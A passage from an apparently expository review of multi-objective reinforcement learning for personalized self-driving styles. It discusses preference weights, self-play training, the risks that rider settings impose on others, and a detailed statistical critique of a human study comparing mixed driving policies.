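The left side is the average rating when each rider picks their own policy, and the right side is the average for the best single policy, which, as explained earlier, no mixture can beat. The argument assumes that riders know what they like, that they travel alone and that their choice affects nobody else. Travelling alone matters because people who share a ride often want different things. If 60% of people want comfort, two strangers sharing a taxi disagree 48% of the time, and four strangers all agree only about 16% of the time.

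### Training one policy for many weights

To build a policy with an adjustable style, developers can train it as Rowe and colleagues do, with random weights $w$ that both score the drive and serve as an input to the network. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(\cdot,w)}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w\cdot r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ lists the separate rewards at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The same action in the same place can now earn a high reward on one trip and a low one on the next, so the network can do well on both only if its output depends on the weights. After training, developers or riders can change the driving by changing the weights, without training again.

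Keeping the rewards separate also makes better use of the data. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) rescores stored experience under other weights, so the network can learn about comfort from a gentle stretch of a trip that was supposed to be fast.

With perfect training, each set of weights gives the policy with the highest weighted total. Changing the weights gradually therefore moves the car from one corner of the convex hull to the next, but not at an even pace. Take the earlier example in which waiting behind a cyclist costs 18 seconds, and a pass takes 3 seconds in the oncoming lane in half of the encounters and 7 in the other half. Suppose the rider sets $\lambda$, the number of seconds of delay that are worth accepting to avoid one second in that lane. The car should overtake if

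$$D>\lambda s,$$

where $D$ is the delay it would avoid and $s$ is the time the pass takes in the oncoming lane. The setting then has these effects:

| Setting of λ | The car overtakes | Average delay | Average time in oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.6 | always | 0 s | 5 s |
| 2.6 to 6 | only when the pass takes 3 seconds | 9 s | 1.5 s |
| Above 6 | never | 18 s | 0 s |

A dial from 0 to 10 would produce only three styles, and turning it from 3 to 5 would change nothing. If encounters vary continuously, the dial works more smoothly and each setting becomes a cutoff. At $\lambda=4$, for example, the car passes whenever it needs less than 4.5 seconds in the oncoming lane. Whether the car passes then depends on the rider's cutoff and the traffic, so each pass has a relevant reason, which a random draw can't provide.

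### Self-play with varied weights

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. It trains a network by self-play, without any human driving data. The network controls all the road users in a simulation and learns from all of them. The simulator, GigaFlow, puts up to 150 road users in each world, and a full training run covers 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

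Each simulated driver has its own weights and can't observe anyone else's. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against traffic. This variety is mainly useful for training, because the policy has to cope with drivers who behave unpredictably, but it also makes the driving style adjustable. Lowering the weight on red lights made the policy more willing to run them.

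In a long simulated test, the trained policy drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents. But the researchers gave every car weights that put safety first, so the result is weak evidence of how safe traffic would be if riders picked their own weights.

Learning many styles may also take more data than learning one, as *CaRL* (2025) argues. It trains a policy on a single simple reward, using about a thousandth as much data as the GigaFlow policy. CaRL's policy scored 93.1 on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, compared with 93.8 for GigaFlow's. The two systems differ in other ways, so the varied weights may account for only part of the difference in data.

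Training with varied weights doesn't guarantee that every weight has the intended effect. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tested this in a smaller system similar to GigaFlow, using a map of Tartu, Estonia. A setting for the car's preferred position in its lane worked almost exactly as intended. Cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so was very low, but raising the penalty above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, had no further effect.

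Raising a weight doesn't help if the reward term is faulty. The researchers set all these weights to the maximum for their benchmark tests, and the car still broke traffic-light rules. In 16% of the 110 violations they inspected, it had swung into the oncoming lane to avoid the line that triggers the red-light penalty. A rider who asked for the most law-abiding setting would have got this behaviour.

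### Settings for comfort, speed and aggressiveness

Surmann and colleagues designed their policy specifically for riders' preferences. It drives in CARLA, a widely used simulator, from camera images in which every pixel has a label for the type of object it shows. Riders control four weights, for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. A separate core reward for collisions, leaving the road, crossing lanes, speeding and progress stays the same for everyone. The speed preference has limits as well. With target speed $v^*$, which depends on the speed limit, and current speed $v$, its reward is

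$$\delta\Big(1-\frac{|v^*-v|}{v^*}\Big),$$

where $\delta$ is a constant. Even a rider who cares only about speed therefore gains nothing when the car exceeds its target.

On a right turn at a T-junction, the car reached about 4.1 m/s with the speed setting and averaged about 2 m/s with the comfort setting. Sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with the comfort setting and peaked at 4.2 m/s² with the aggressive one. The researchers then ran 480 drives, testing each of the four weights at six levels with the others chosen at random. More weight on speed made the car faster, and more weight on comfort made it slower and reduced jerk. More weight on aggressiveness increased both acceleration and jerk. The differences between the lowest and highest weights were all far too large to be due to chance.

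The car didn't drive well, though. It completed 57% of the route on average, over seven routes, with ten separately trained agents and 540 sets of weights for each. Its driving score, which also counts violations, was 42 out of 100, and the experiment ignored traffic lights. The published collision rates are averages over all the settings, so they don't show whether aggressive cars crashed more often. The core reward doesn't rule this out, because it is one term in a sum and a large enough reward for style could outweigh it. The experiment shows that the settings change the driving, but the weights came from a computer, so it doesn't show that riders would like the result.

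### Choosing from finished policies

Most riders would find it hard to say how much weight they put on jerk. They may find it easier to choose among a few finished policies after seeing what each one does. *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues, 2023) introduces MO-DeepDrive Zero, a benchmark for this kind of research. It adapts a simple driving simulator, which gave the car a single weighted total, to report each term separately: distance to the destination, arrival, acceleration forces, jerk and, in the harder tasks, collisions and lane violations.

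The benchmark has three tasks: driving to a random point, doing the same with a stationary bicycle in the way, and crossing an intersection where another car is turning. For the first task, the researchers computed a set of Pareto-optimal policies and presented five of them. One suits a rider who cares more about comfort and smoothness than about getting closer to the destination, and another suits a rider with the opposite priorities. The smoothest policy hardly moved. It is Pareto optimal because no policy can be smoother than standing still, but someone has to remove it before riders see the options.

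The benchmark also covers preferences that a weighted sum can't express. A rider might forgive one jolt but not three, so the right action depends on how rough the ride has been so far. Ajridi and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards and a rider whose satisfaction is the sum of the squares of the two totals. The trip has already earned 1 and 5, and the car can add either 5 and 1 or 3 and 4. The second option is better for the whole trip, because it brings the totals to 4 and 9 ($4^2+9^2=97$), while the first brings them to 6 and 6 ($6^2+6^2=72$). A car that considered only the next step would choose the first option, because $5^2+1^2=26$ and $3^2+4^2=25$.

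The researchers therefore give the network the running totals as an additional input. They tested this on the bicycle task with a formula that penalizes standing still and penalizes rough driving more when the car is making progress. The modified algorithm learned consistently. A standard algorithm, which applied the formula to each step separately, learned to drive away from the bicycle and the destination. Neither algorithm learned to handle the intersection, so the benchmark provides no evidence yet that such a list of policies would work in traffic.

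### Asking at the moment of decision

A car could also learn a rider's preferred style without offering settings. It could copy how the rider drives, but Bıyık and Sadigh cite earlier research suggesting that people's preferences tend to differ from the driving they demonstrate. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) has the car ask the rider during the trip, but only when the answer is likely to matter.

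The car begins with policies trained for many possible riders and a probability for each type of rider. At each step, it considers pairs of actions it could ask about and estimates how much the answer would help. The idea is

$$\text{value of asking}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[Q(a)\mid\text{answer}]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[Q(a)],$$

where $Q(a)$ is how good action $a$ would be for the rider. If the best question is worth more than a set threshold, the car asks it and updates the probabilities. (The published formula chooses the best action separately for each type of rider before averaging. Taken literally, it would make every question worth exactly zero, so it probably contains a slip.)

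For example, suppose the car comes up behind a slower vehicle, and the rider is equally likely to be hurried or relaxed. A hurried rider would rate overtaking at 10 and waiting at 2, while a relaxed rider would rate them at 0 and 8. If the car doesn't ask, it gets an average of 5 from either action or from tossing a coin. If it asks first, it gets 10 or 8, for an average of 9, so asking adds 4. When both types of rider want the same thing, asking adds nothing and the car doesn't ask.

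Myers and colleagues tested the method with 22 people on a simulated crowded highway. Participants named a preferred lane and a speed between 20 and 30 m/s, then answered the car's questions over five drives with each of three methods. In the other two methods, the car asked either when it was most uncertain or at random times.

| When the car asked | Questions asked | Difference from preferred speed | Time in preferred lane | "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) |
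|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the answer was valuable | 8.2 | 7.9% | 56% | 5.4 |
| When it was uncertain | 10.3 | 14.7% | 51% | 4.7 |
| At random times | 8.8 | 11.3% | 47% | 4.3 |

The method had the best result in every column, although the differences in the lane column are small compared with their standard errors. About eight questions were enough to bring the car fairly close to people's preferred speed.

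But many participants wanted two incompatible things, because a car that stays in one lane has to drive at the speed of the vehicles in it. Participants said beforehand whether speed or lane mattered more to them, and the researchers measured only that preference. The table therefore doesn't show how much people gave up on the other preference. Asking questions helped the car find out which preference came first, but it couldn't remove the conflict between them.

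The method also assumes that people answer immediately. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in city traffic, where a gap may close before the rider has read the question. The method seems more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether to leave a slow lane on a motorway.

### When others bear the cost

A rider who sets the car to overtake sooner gets all of the time saved but bears only part of the added risk. In the rule for passing a cyclist, suppose the right value of $\lambda$ is 6 when everybody's risk counts, so the car should pass only if it needs less than 3 seconds in the oncoming lane. A rider who bears half the risk and ignores the rest would set $\lambda$ to 3, and the car would then accept passes of up to 6 seconds.

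Other road users can't protect themselves by choosing a careful setting for their own cars. Sisask and colleagues simulated cars with different penalties for crashing, and in 49% of the collisions between cars, one of the two had a penalty below 0.1. The researchers drew the penalties evenly between 0 and 1, so fewer than a fifth of all pairs contained such a car. These pairs were therefore at least four times as likely to collide as the others. The other car's penalty made little difference. The simulation may exaggerate the effect, since cars with penalties below 0.5 keep driving after a collision and can hit something else, but it makes sense that one careful driver can't prevent a crash that the other does little to avoid.

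It makes no difference to the cyclist whether a rider or a random number chose the driving style. If 40% of riders choose to overtake early, the cyclist faces the same odds of being overtaken early as with a mixture that does so 40% of the time. Letting riders choose therefore settles the conflict among riders but not the one between riders and cyclists.

### Driver settings on public roads

According to SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*, Tesla let drivers cap how far Full Self-Driving would exceed the speed limit until it removed the option in July 2026. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's constant attention. The following month, police in Parker stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software, but the police replied that drivers remain legally responsible when they use it.

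Removing the cap took a choice away from drivers but left them responsible for the result. Removing only the upper part of its range would have been easier to justify, because a driver who wants to go 15 mph over the speed limit puts others in extra danger, while one who wants to stay at the limit does not.

Outside groups have objected to the speeds themselves, regardless of who chose them. Nearby cyclists and children have no say in how the cars drive. In a Belgian road-safety group's test around Brussels, Tesla's Full Self-Driving broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*. In the United States, NHTSA is reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency puts the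 fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

### Who sets the range

Somebody therefore has to decide which settings riders may use. The ranges used in training are a poor guide because they deliberately include settings that barely penalize collisions. Rowe and colleagues trained their policy with twelve random weights, but for actual use they fix all twelve at a single "careful-driver" setting, so the developers choose the style and riders have no say. Surmann and colleagues leave the core driving task to the developers and let riders choose the style, which is closer to the control a passenger can reasonably expect.

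Limiting the weights isn't enough, because the same change in a weight can have no effect in one place and a large effect in another. Testing every combination is also impractical, since twelve weights at three levels each give 531,441 settings, compared with the five policies to test in the driving study. A company could instead offer a few named styles, test each against the safety floor, and set limits on speed and on gaps to other vehicles that no style can override. Regulators could set those limits and leave the rest to manufacturers, much as Censi and colleagues suggest for the priorities in a rulebook.

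Letting riders choose can also push the fleet's average over a limit. Suppose each 5-second pass is acceptable on its own, but the earlier average limit of 2 seconds applies to the whole fleet, so at most 40% of cars can overtake. If 60% of riders ask for the quick style, the average would be 3 seconds, and the company has to turn some of them down. It could charge for the quick style, which favours richer riders, or hold a lottery among those who asked. Granting two thirds of the requests would meet the limit, and 80% of all riders would get the style they wanted. If the company instead drew a style at random for every rider, with the same 40% chance of the quick one, only 48% would get the style they wanted.

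## Testing the mixture on people

People can dislike a mixture even when it meets its target set, so the last step is to show it to them. Bhatia and colleagues did this in a second phase of their driving study, with 41 people from the same online marketplace. The participants compared each of the two computed mixtures with each of the five base policies, on the five criteria and overall, but did not compare the mixtures with each other.

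| Mixture | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, computed for $S_1$ | 9% | 15% | 30% | 15% | 31% |
| R2, computed for $S_2$ | 1% | 1% | 31% | 2% | 65% |

Because a mixture drives differently each time, Bhatia and colleagues recorded five runs of it in each of the three worlds, with a new draw every 18 time steps. They warned participants in the instructions that some of the software acted at random. They couldn't guarantee that the same people would take part in both phases, so to keep the two groups similar, they recruited only in the United States and started both phases at the same time on the same day of the week.

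The researchers had two hypotheses. The first was that some target set has a Blackwell winner that does better than the policy that won the overall comparisons. The second was that the Blackwell winners for target sets fixed in advance do better than the winners under linear weights. Policy C had won the overall comparisons and won under all nine sets of weights, so they reduced both hypotheses to whether people prefer at least one of the two mixtures to C.

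These are the shares of participants who chose the mixture for their own ride:

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 66% | 76% | 29% | 59% | 39% |
| R2 | 66% | 73% | 66% | 56% | 51% |

R2 beat C by 27 votes to 14, which the researchers took as support for both hypotheses. R1 lost clearly to C and also lost to E.

### How strong the evidence is

The researchers tested R2's result against the possibility that people have no preference for it over C. If each of the 41 people had in effect tossed a coin, the chance of 14 or fewer votes for C would be

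$$\sum_{x=0}^{14}\binom{41}{x}\,2^{-41}\approx0.0298,$$

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

But the hypothesis was that some target set works, and the researchers tried two, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds by luck. That chance is between 3% and 6%, depending on how closely people's answers about the two mixtures are related. The standard correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025, and the result's p-value is above that. One more vote for R2 would have lowered the p-value to about 0.014, so the result is borderline. A 95% confidence interval for R2's true share of votes against C runs from about 50% to just under 80%.

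By the same test, the evidence that people preferred C to R1 is stronger than the evidence that they preferred R2 to C. If people had no preference, the chance of 12 or fewer votes for R1 would be about 0.006. This matters for the second hypothesis, which is stated for target sets fixed in advance, without the qualification that only one of them has to work. The researchers computed two mixtures from such sets, and people preferred only one of them to C.

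The sample was also too small for the question. If 60% of people really prefer R2 to C, a study with 41 participants had only about a 27% chance of finding a significant difference. R2 got 27 of the 41 votes, or 66%, which was the minimum for a significant result. Any significant result would therefore have exaggerated a true share of 60%.

The comparison with E also makes the victory less impressive. R2 got 21 votes to E's 20, and E is a single policy that needs no random draws. In the first phase, 61% had preferred C to E. Together, the results suggest that people prefer C to E and R2 to C, but have no preference between R2 and E. This could be a real cycle, but it could also be due to chance, because 61% is within two standard errors of an even split.

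All four referees of the paper by Bhatia and colleagues thought that the study was limited or lacked detail, but none raised the problem of testing two mixtures. One wrote that its scope and scale made it hard to predict how users would behave in other domains. Another found the advantage unconvincing with so few datasets and rival methods, and a third wanted to know which tests the researchers had run and on how many people. The researchers replied that the tests supported their hypotheses at the 95% level despite the small sample, but that is true only of a one-sided test of R2. They also promised to examine how much the results depended on the choice of weights and target sets, but the 2021 version of the paper contains no such analysis.

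### Do votes average within a single criterion?

The researchers chose the probabilities for R1 and R2 by assuming that votes average within each criterion, though not overall. The mixtures' actual scores from the second phase can be used to check this assumption. The predictions below are calculated from the first-phase tables, not taken from the paper.

| Against Policy C | C1 less aggressive | C2 predictable | C3 quick | C4 conservative | C5 low collision risk | Overall |
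|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2, predicted | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R2, observed | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| R1, predicted | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| R1, observed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

R2 matched the prediction only on quickness. On the other four criteria, it scored higher against C than any of the five base policies had. If votes averaged exactly, no choice of probabilities could have produced these scores. R1 scored far below the prediction on those four criteria, and on C1 and C4 it did worse against C than even Policy B had. On quickness, R1 scored 29 percentage points above the prediction.

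Some of these gaps are sampling error, since the predictions and the observations each come from around 40 people. But over all 50 scores (two mixtures, each compared with five rivals on five criteria), the predictions were off by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with the 7 or so that sampling error would produce. About ten of the 50 predictions were off by more than two standard errors, when chance alone would produce two or three. The ten aren't independent, because a viewer who finds a car aggressive will probably also call it risky and not very conservative.

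The same averaging formula missed the ten overall scores by about 10 percentage points, slightly less than it missed the scores on single criteria. This weakens the suggestion by Bhatia and colleagues that votes average on each criterion and only the overall verdict departs from the average. If they were right, the formula should predict the single-criterion scores well and the overall scores poorly. R2 did better overall than averaging would suggest, but people also rated it less aggressive, more predictable, more conservative and safer than C, so we don't need a special rule for combining criteria to explain its win.

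### Why the predictions may have failed

One possible cause is that different people took part in the two phases. However, a lower opinion of C in the second group would not explain both results. It would have made both R1 and R2 do better than predicted, since the same 41 people judged both against C, but R1 did worse.

A second possibility is that votes lose information about how strongly people prefer one policy to another. Suppose half of the viewers find Policy X much smoother than Policy Z and Policy Y slightly rougher than Z, while the other half find the reverse. X and Y then each win 50% of comparisons with Z. But anyone who averages over an equal mixture of X and Y will find it smoother than Z overall, so the mixture could win 100%. Its vote share would then not be the average of X's and Y's, even though each person averaged perfectly. Economists face a related problem when they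 test whether people average over the outcomes of a lottery. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines how to do this when the data come from people with different preferences.

This could help explain R1's quickness. Policy B was much faster than the others, so even 15% of its driving might put the car visibly ahead of C. But it doesn't explain R2's scores. R2 consists almost entirely of C and E, so a person who averaged in this way would normally prefer it to C only if they preferred E to C. On each criterion, only around 40% of the first group did.

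A third possibility is that switching policies during a run creates a new way of driving. The researchers told a referee that they had chosen an interval of 18 steps, three times the planning horizon, so that the car's behaviour would vary without disrupting each policy's planning. But each policy still starts from wherever the previous one left the car. A car that moves into the centre lane under E and then drives cautiously under C may have more room around it than C gets on its own. On this view, viewers were judging a sixth and a seventh policy, and nobody could have worked out their scores from those of the first five.

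R1 fits this explanation too. It changes policy more often than R2, and more than half of its 80-step runs contain at least one stretch of B. If one alarming manoeuvre shapes a viewer's impression of the whole run, R1 should look almost as aggressive as B. Its caution scores against C were as low as B's or lower. However, when participants compared R1 and B directly, 80% found R1 less aggressive.

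Other experiments avoid the problem by keeping the driving style fixed. *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, a study of people's trust in automated vehicles, deliberately used the same style in ordinary driving and in conflicts with other road users, so its participants could judge the style itself. The people who watched R1 and R2 judged the styles and the changes between them together, so the results can't show how much each affected their judgments.

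The fourth possible cause is luck in the recordings. A clip shows what the car happened to draw, and the proportions can differ from the intended probabilities. E should use R2 for 65% of the driving time, but R2's actual share would typically be off by about 15 percentage points with one run in each world, and by about 6.5 with five. If everyone watched the same recordings, as seems likely, more participants wouldn't have reduced this error. A smooth set of runs could have made R2 look better than C to all 41 people.

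The study doesn't contain enough information to tell these causes apart. The new driving style seems the most likely to have contributed, because it could lower R1's scores and raise R2's, but luck in the recordings could do the same.

### Why R1 lost

R1 lost even though the algorithm solved the problem it was given. On the first-phase data, Policy E, R1 and R2 all meet $S_1$, so they are equally good by the definition of a Blackwell winner. But 61% of the participants preferred E to R1.

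The researchers' software affected which of the tied winners they got. They computed both mixtures with CVX, a general package for convex problems, rather than with the exponentiated-gradient method from their appendix. CVX's usual solvers tend to stop in the middle of a region of tied solutions, which would explain why R1 spreads its probability over all five policies.

Breaking ties by the largest margin would have changed the experiment. On the first-phase data, this rule gives about 32% C and 68% E for $S_1$, which is the same mixture as for $S_2$ and almost identical to R2. The researchers would then have had only one test to run and no correction to make. This is easy to see in hindsight, and it doesn't prove that a larger margin on paper generally leads to a policy that people like better.

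R1 also missed its target set, $S_1$. In the second phase, its scores against C were below the minimums by 0.08 on low aggression, 0.10 on conservativeness and 0.08 on collision risk. Its distance from the set was therefore 0.10, which is larger than that of any of the five base policies in the first phase. R2 missed $S_2$ by only 0.01, on quickness against B. It also met every minimum in $S_1$, even though the researchers had computed it for $S_2$.

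If the designer described people's wishes correctly, a mixture well inside the target set should do well with people. R1 never reached the target set $S_1$, so its result can't show whether $S_1$ described those wishes badly. R2 was inside $S_1$ and did well, which is weak evidence that $S_1$ described them correctly. R2's result also counts against the formula that the researchers used to predict which mixtures would reach $S_1$.

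### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the driving study with new participants. The closest successor is by Zhang and colleagues, who generalized the Blackwell winner, but both their policies and their judges are language models. They avoided some of the driving study's weaknesses by comparing the finished models on 500 prompts not used in training, whereas the driving study had three worlds, and by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaging five answers.

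The format of the driving study is still in use. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) had 21 people compare pairs of overhead videos of traffic in seven scenarios, to check whether an automatic ranking of trajectories seemed reasonable to people who had only the same simplified view as the system. The paper describes the survey as a benchmark, not a representative sample of the population, and it doesn't test mixtures.

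Small samples are common in this kind of research. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* notes that low statistical power is widespread in studies of human–robot interaction and that replications are rare, partly because research groups use different and often expensive robots. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) asked whether the field could have the same problem as other research on human behaviour, where many well-known effects failed to reappear in large replications. The driving study should be easier to repeat than most because it needs only a simple simulator and an online survey.

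### A better test

Before recruiting anyone for a new study, researchers should publish the target set, the tie-breaking rule, the main comparisons and the statistical test, so that they can't choose them after seeing the data. They can still compute the probabilities from first-phase data, as long as they fix the rule for doing so in advance. If they want to try several target sets, they should say so and correct for the number of tests.

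Researchers should also compare the mixture with stronger alternatives than C. One is E, the best base policy according to the target set. Another is a single deterministic policy trained to drive somewhere between C and E. A third would follow a fixed schedule, such as one stretch of C followed by two of E, repeated. Over a long drive, this schedule would use the same two styles in nearly the same proportions as R2, but without randomness. It would switch somewhat more often, after two out of every three stretches, compared with about half of them for R2. If people liked the mixture better than C but no better than the schedule, they would be responding to the combination of styles and not to the randomness.

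Single trips and repeated trips need separate groups of participants. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey of decisions with several objectives, notes that a mixture delivers its intended averages only after many runs. In the first group, the car would draw a base policy once, and each person would compare one whole trip with one trip by C. The mixture's share of votes would then be the average of its base policies' shares, apart from sampling error. For R2, the first-phase data predict a share of about 42% against C. In the second group, each person would watch, say, ten trips by each policy and judge them together, as a daily user of the service would. If the mixture won only in the second group, people would like it as a service even though most would choose C for a single trip.

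The single-trip group is also a case where averaging is a natural assumption. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) assumes that a person accepts a lottery over several options when a weighted average reaches that person's threshold. The averaging covers only the decision maker's random choice among the options, for example when different applicants or time periods get different fixed rules. It doesn't cover redrawing a policy in the middle of a trip, because the stretches of driving affect each other.

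Each participant should see freshly drawn recordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set of runs. The same people should also compare some of the base policies, including C with E. The researchers could then use those answers to predict the mixture's scores, and any gap between the predicted and actual scores couldn't come from a difference between groups of people.

The questions could be better. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) also collected preferences about self-driving cars. It avoided labels that might favour one option, such as "first" and "second" or "left" and "right". Participants were asked for their reasons and how confident they were in each answer. Confidence ratings would help distinguish 66% who barely noticed a difference from 66% who strongly disliked C.

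Overhead clips are also a poor way to judge a ride. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had people ride in a moving simulator on a simulated British road and rate three automated driving styles for comfort and naturalness. Testing hundreds of participants this way would be too expensive, but a smaller group could be tested to check whether people still like the mixture when they feel the changes between policies.

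For the online part, the researchers need enough people to detect a modest preference. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 split, with the threshold of 0.025 that two one-sided tests require. The number of people is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\times\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.1}\right)^2\approx194,$$

where 0.1 is the distance between 60% and an even split, 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Each group therefore needs about 200 participants, nearly five times as many as in the second phase. For a 90% chance, it would need about 260. With 200 people in each group, it would also be hard to miss a difference between 42% for single trips and 60% for repeated ones.

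The researchers could build a replication into the study by recruiting twice as many people. *No Evidence for an Effect of the Smell of Hexanal on Trust*, a preregistered experiment on whether a smell makes people trust a robot more, did this on a smaller scale. The power calculation gave a sample size of 45, so the experimenters recruited 90 people and assigned them alternately to two samples, so that the results from one could be checked against the other. An earlier study with 82 participants had reported a fairly large effect of the smell, but the new one found no evidence for it.
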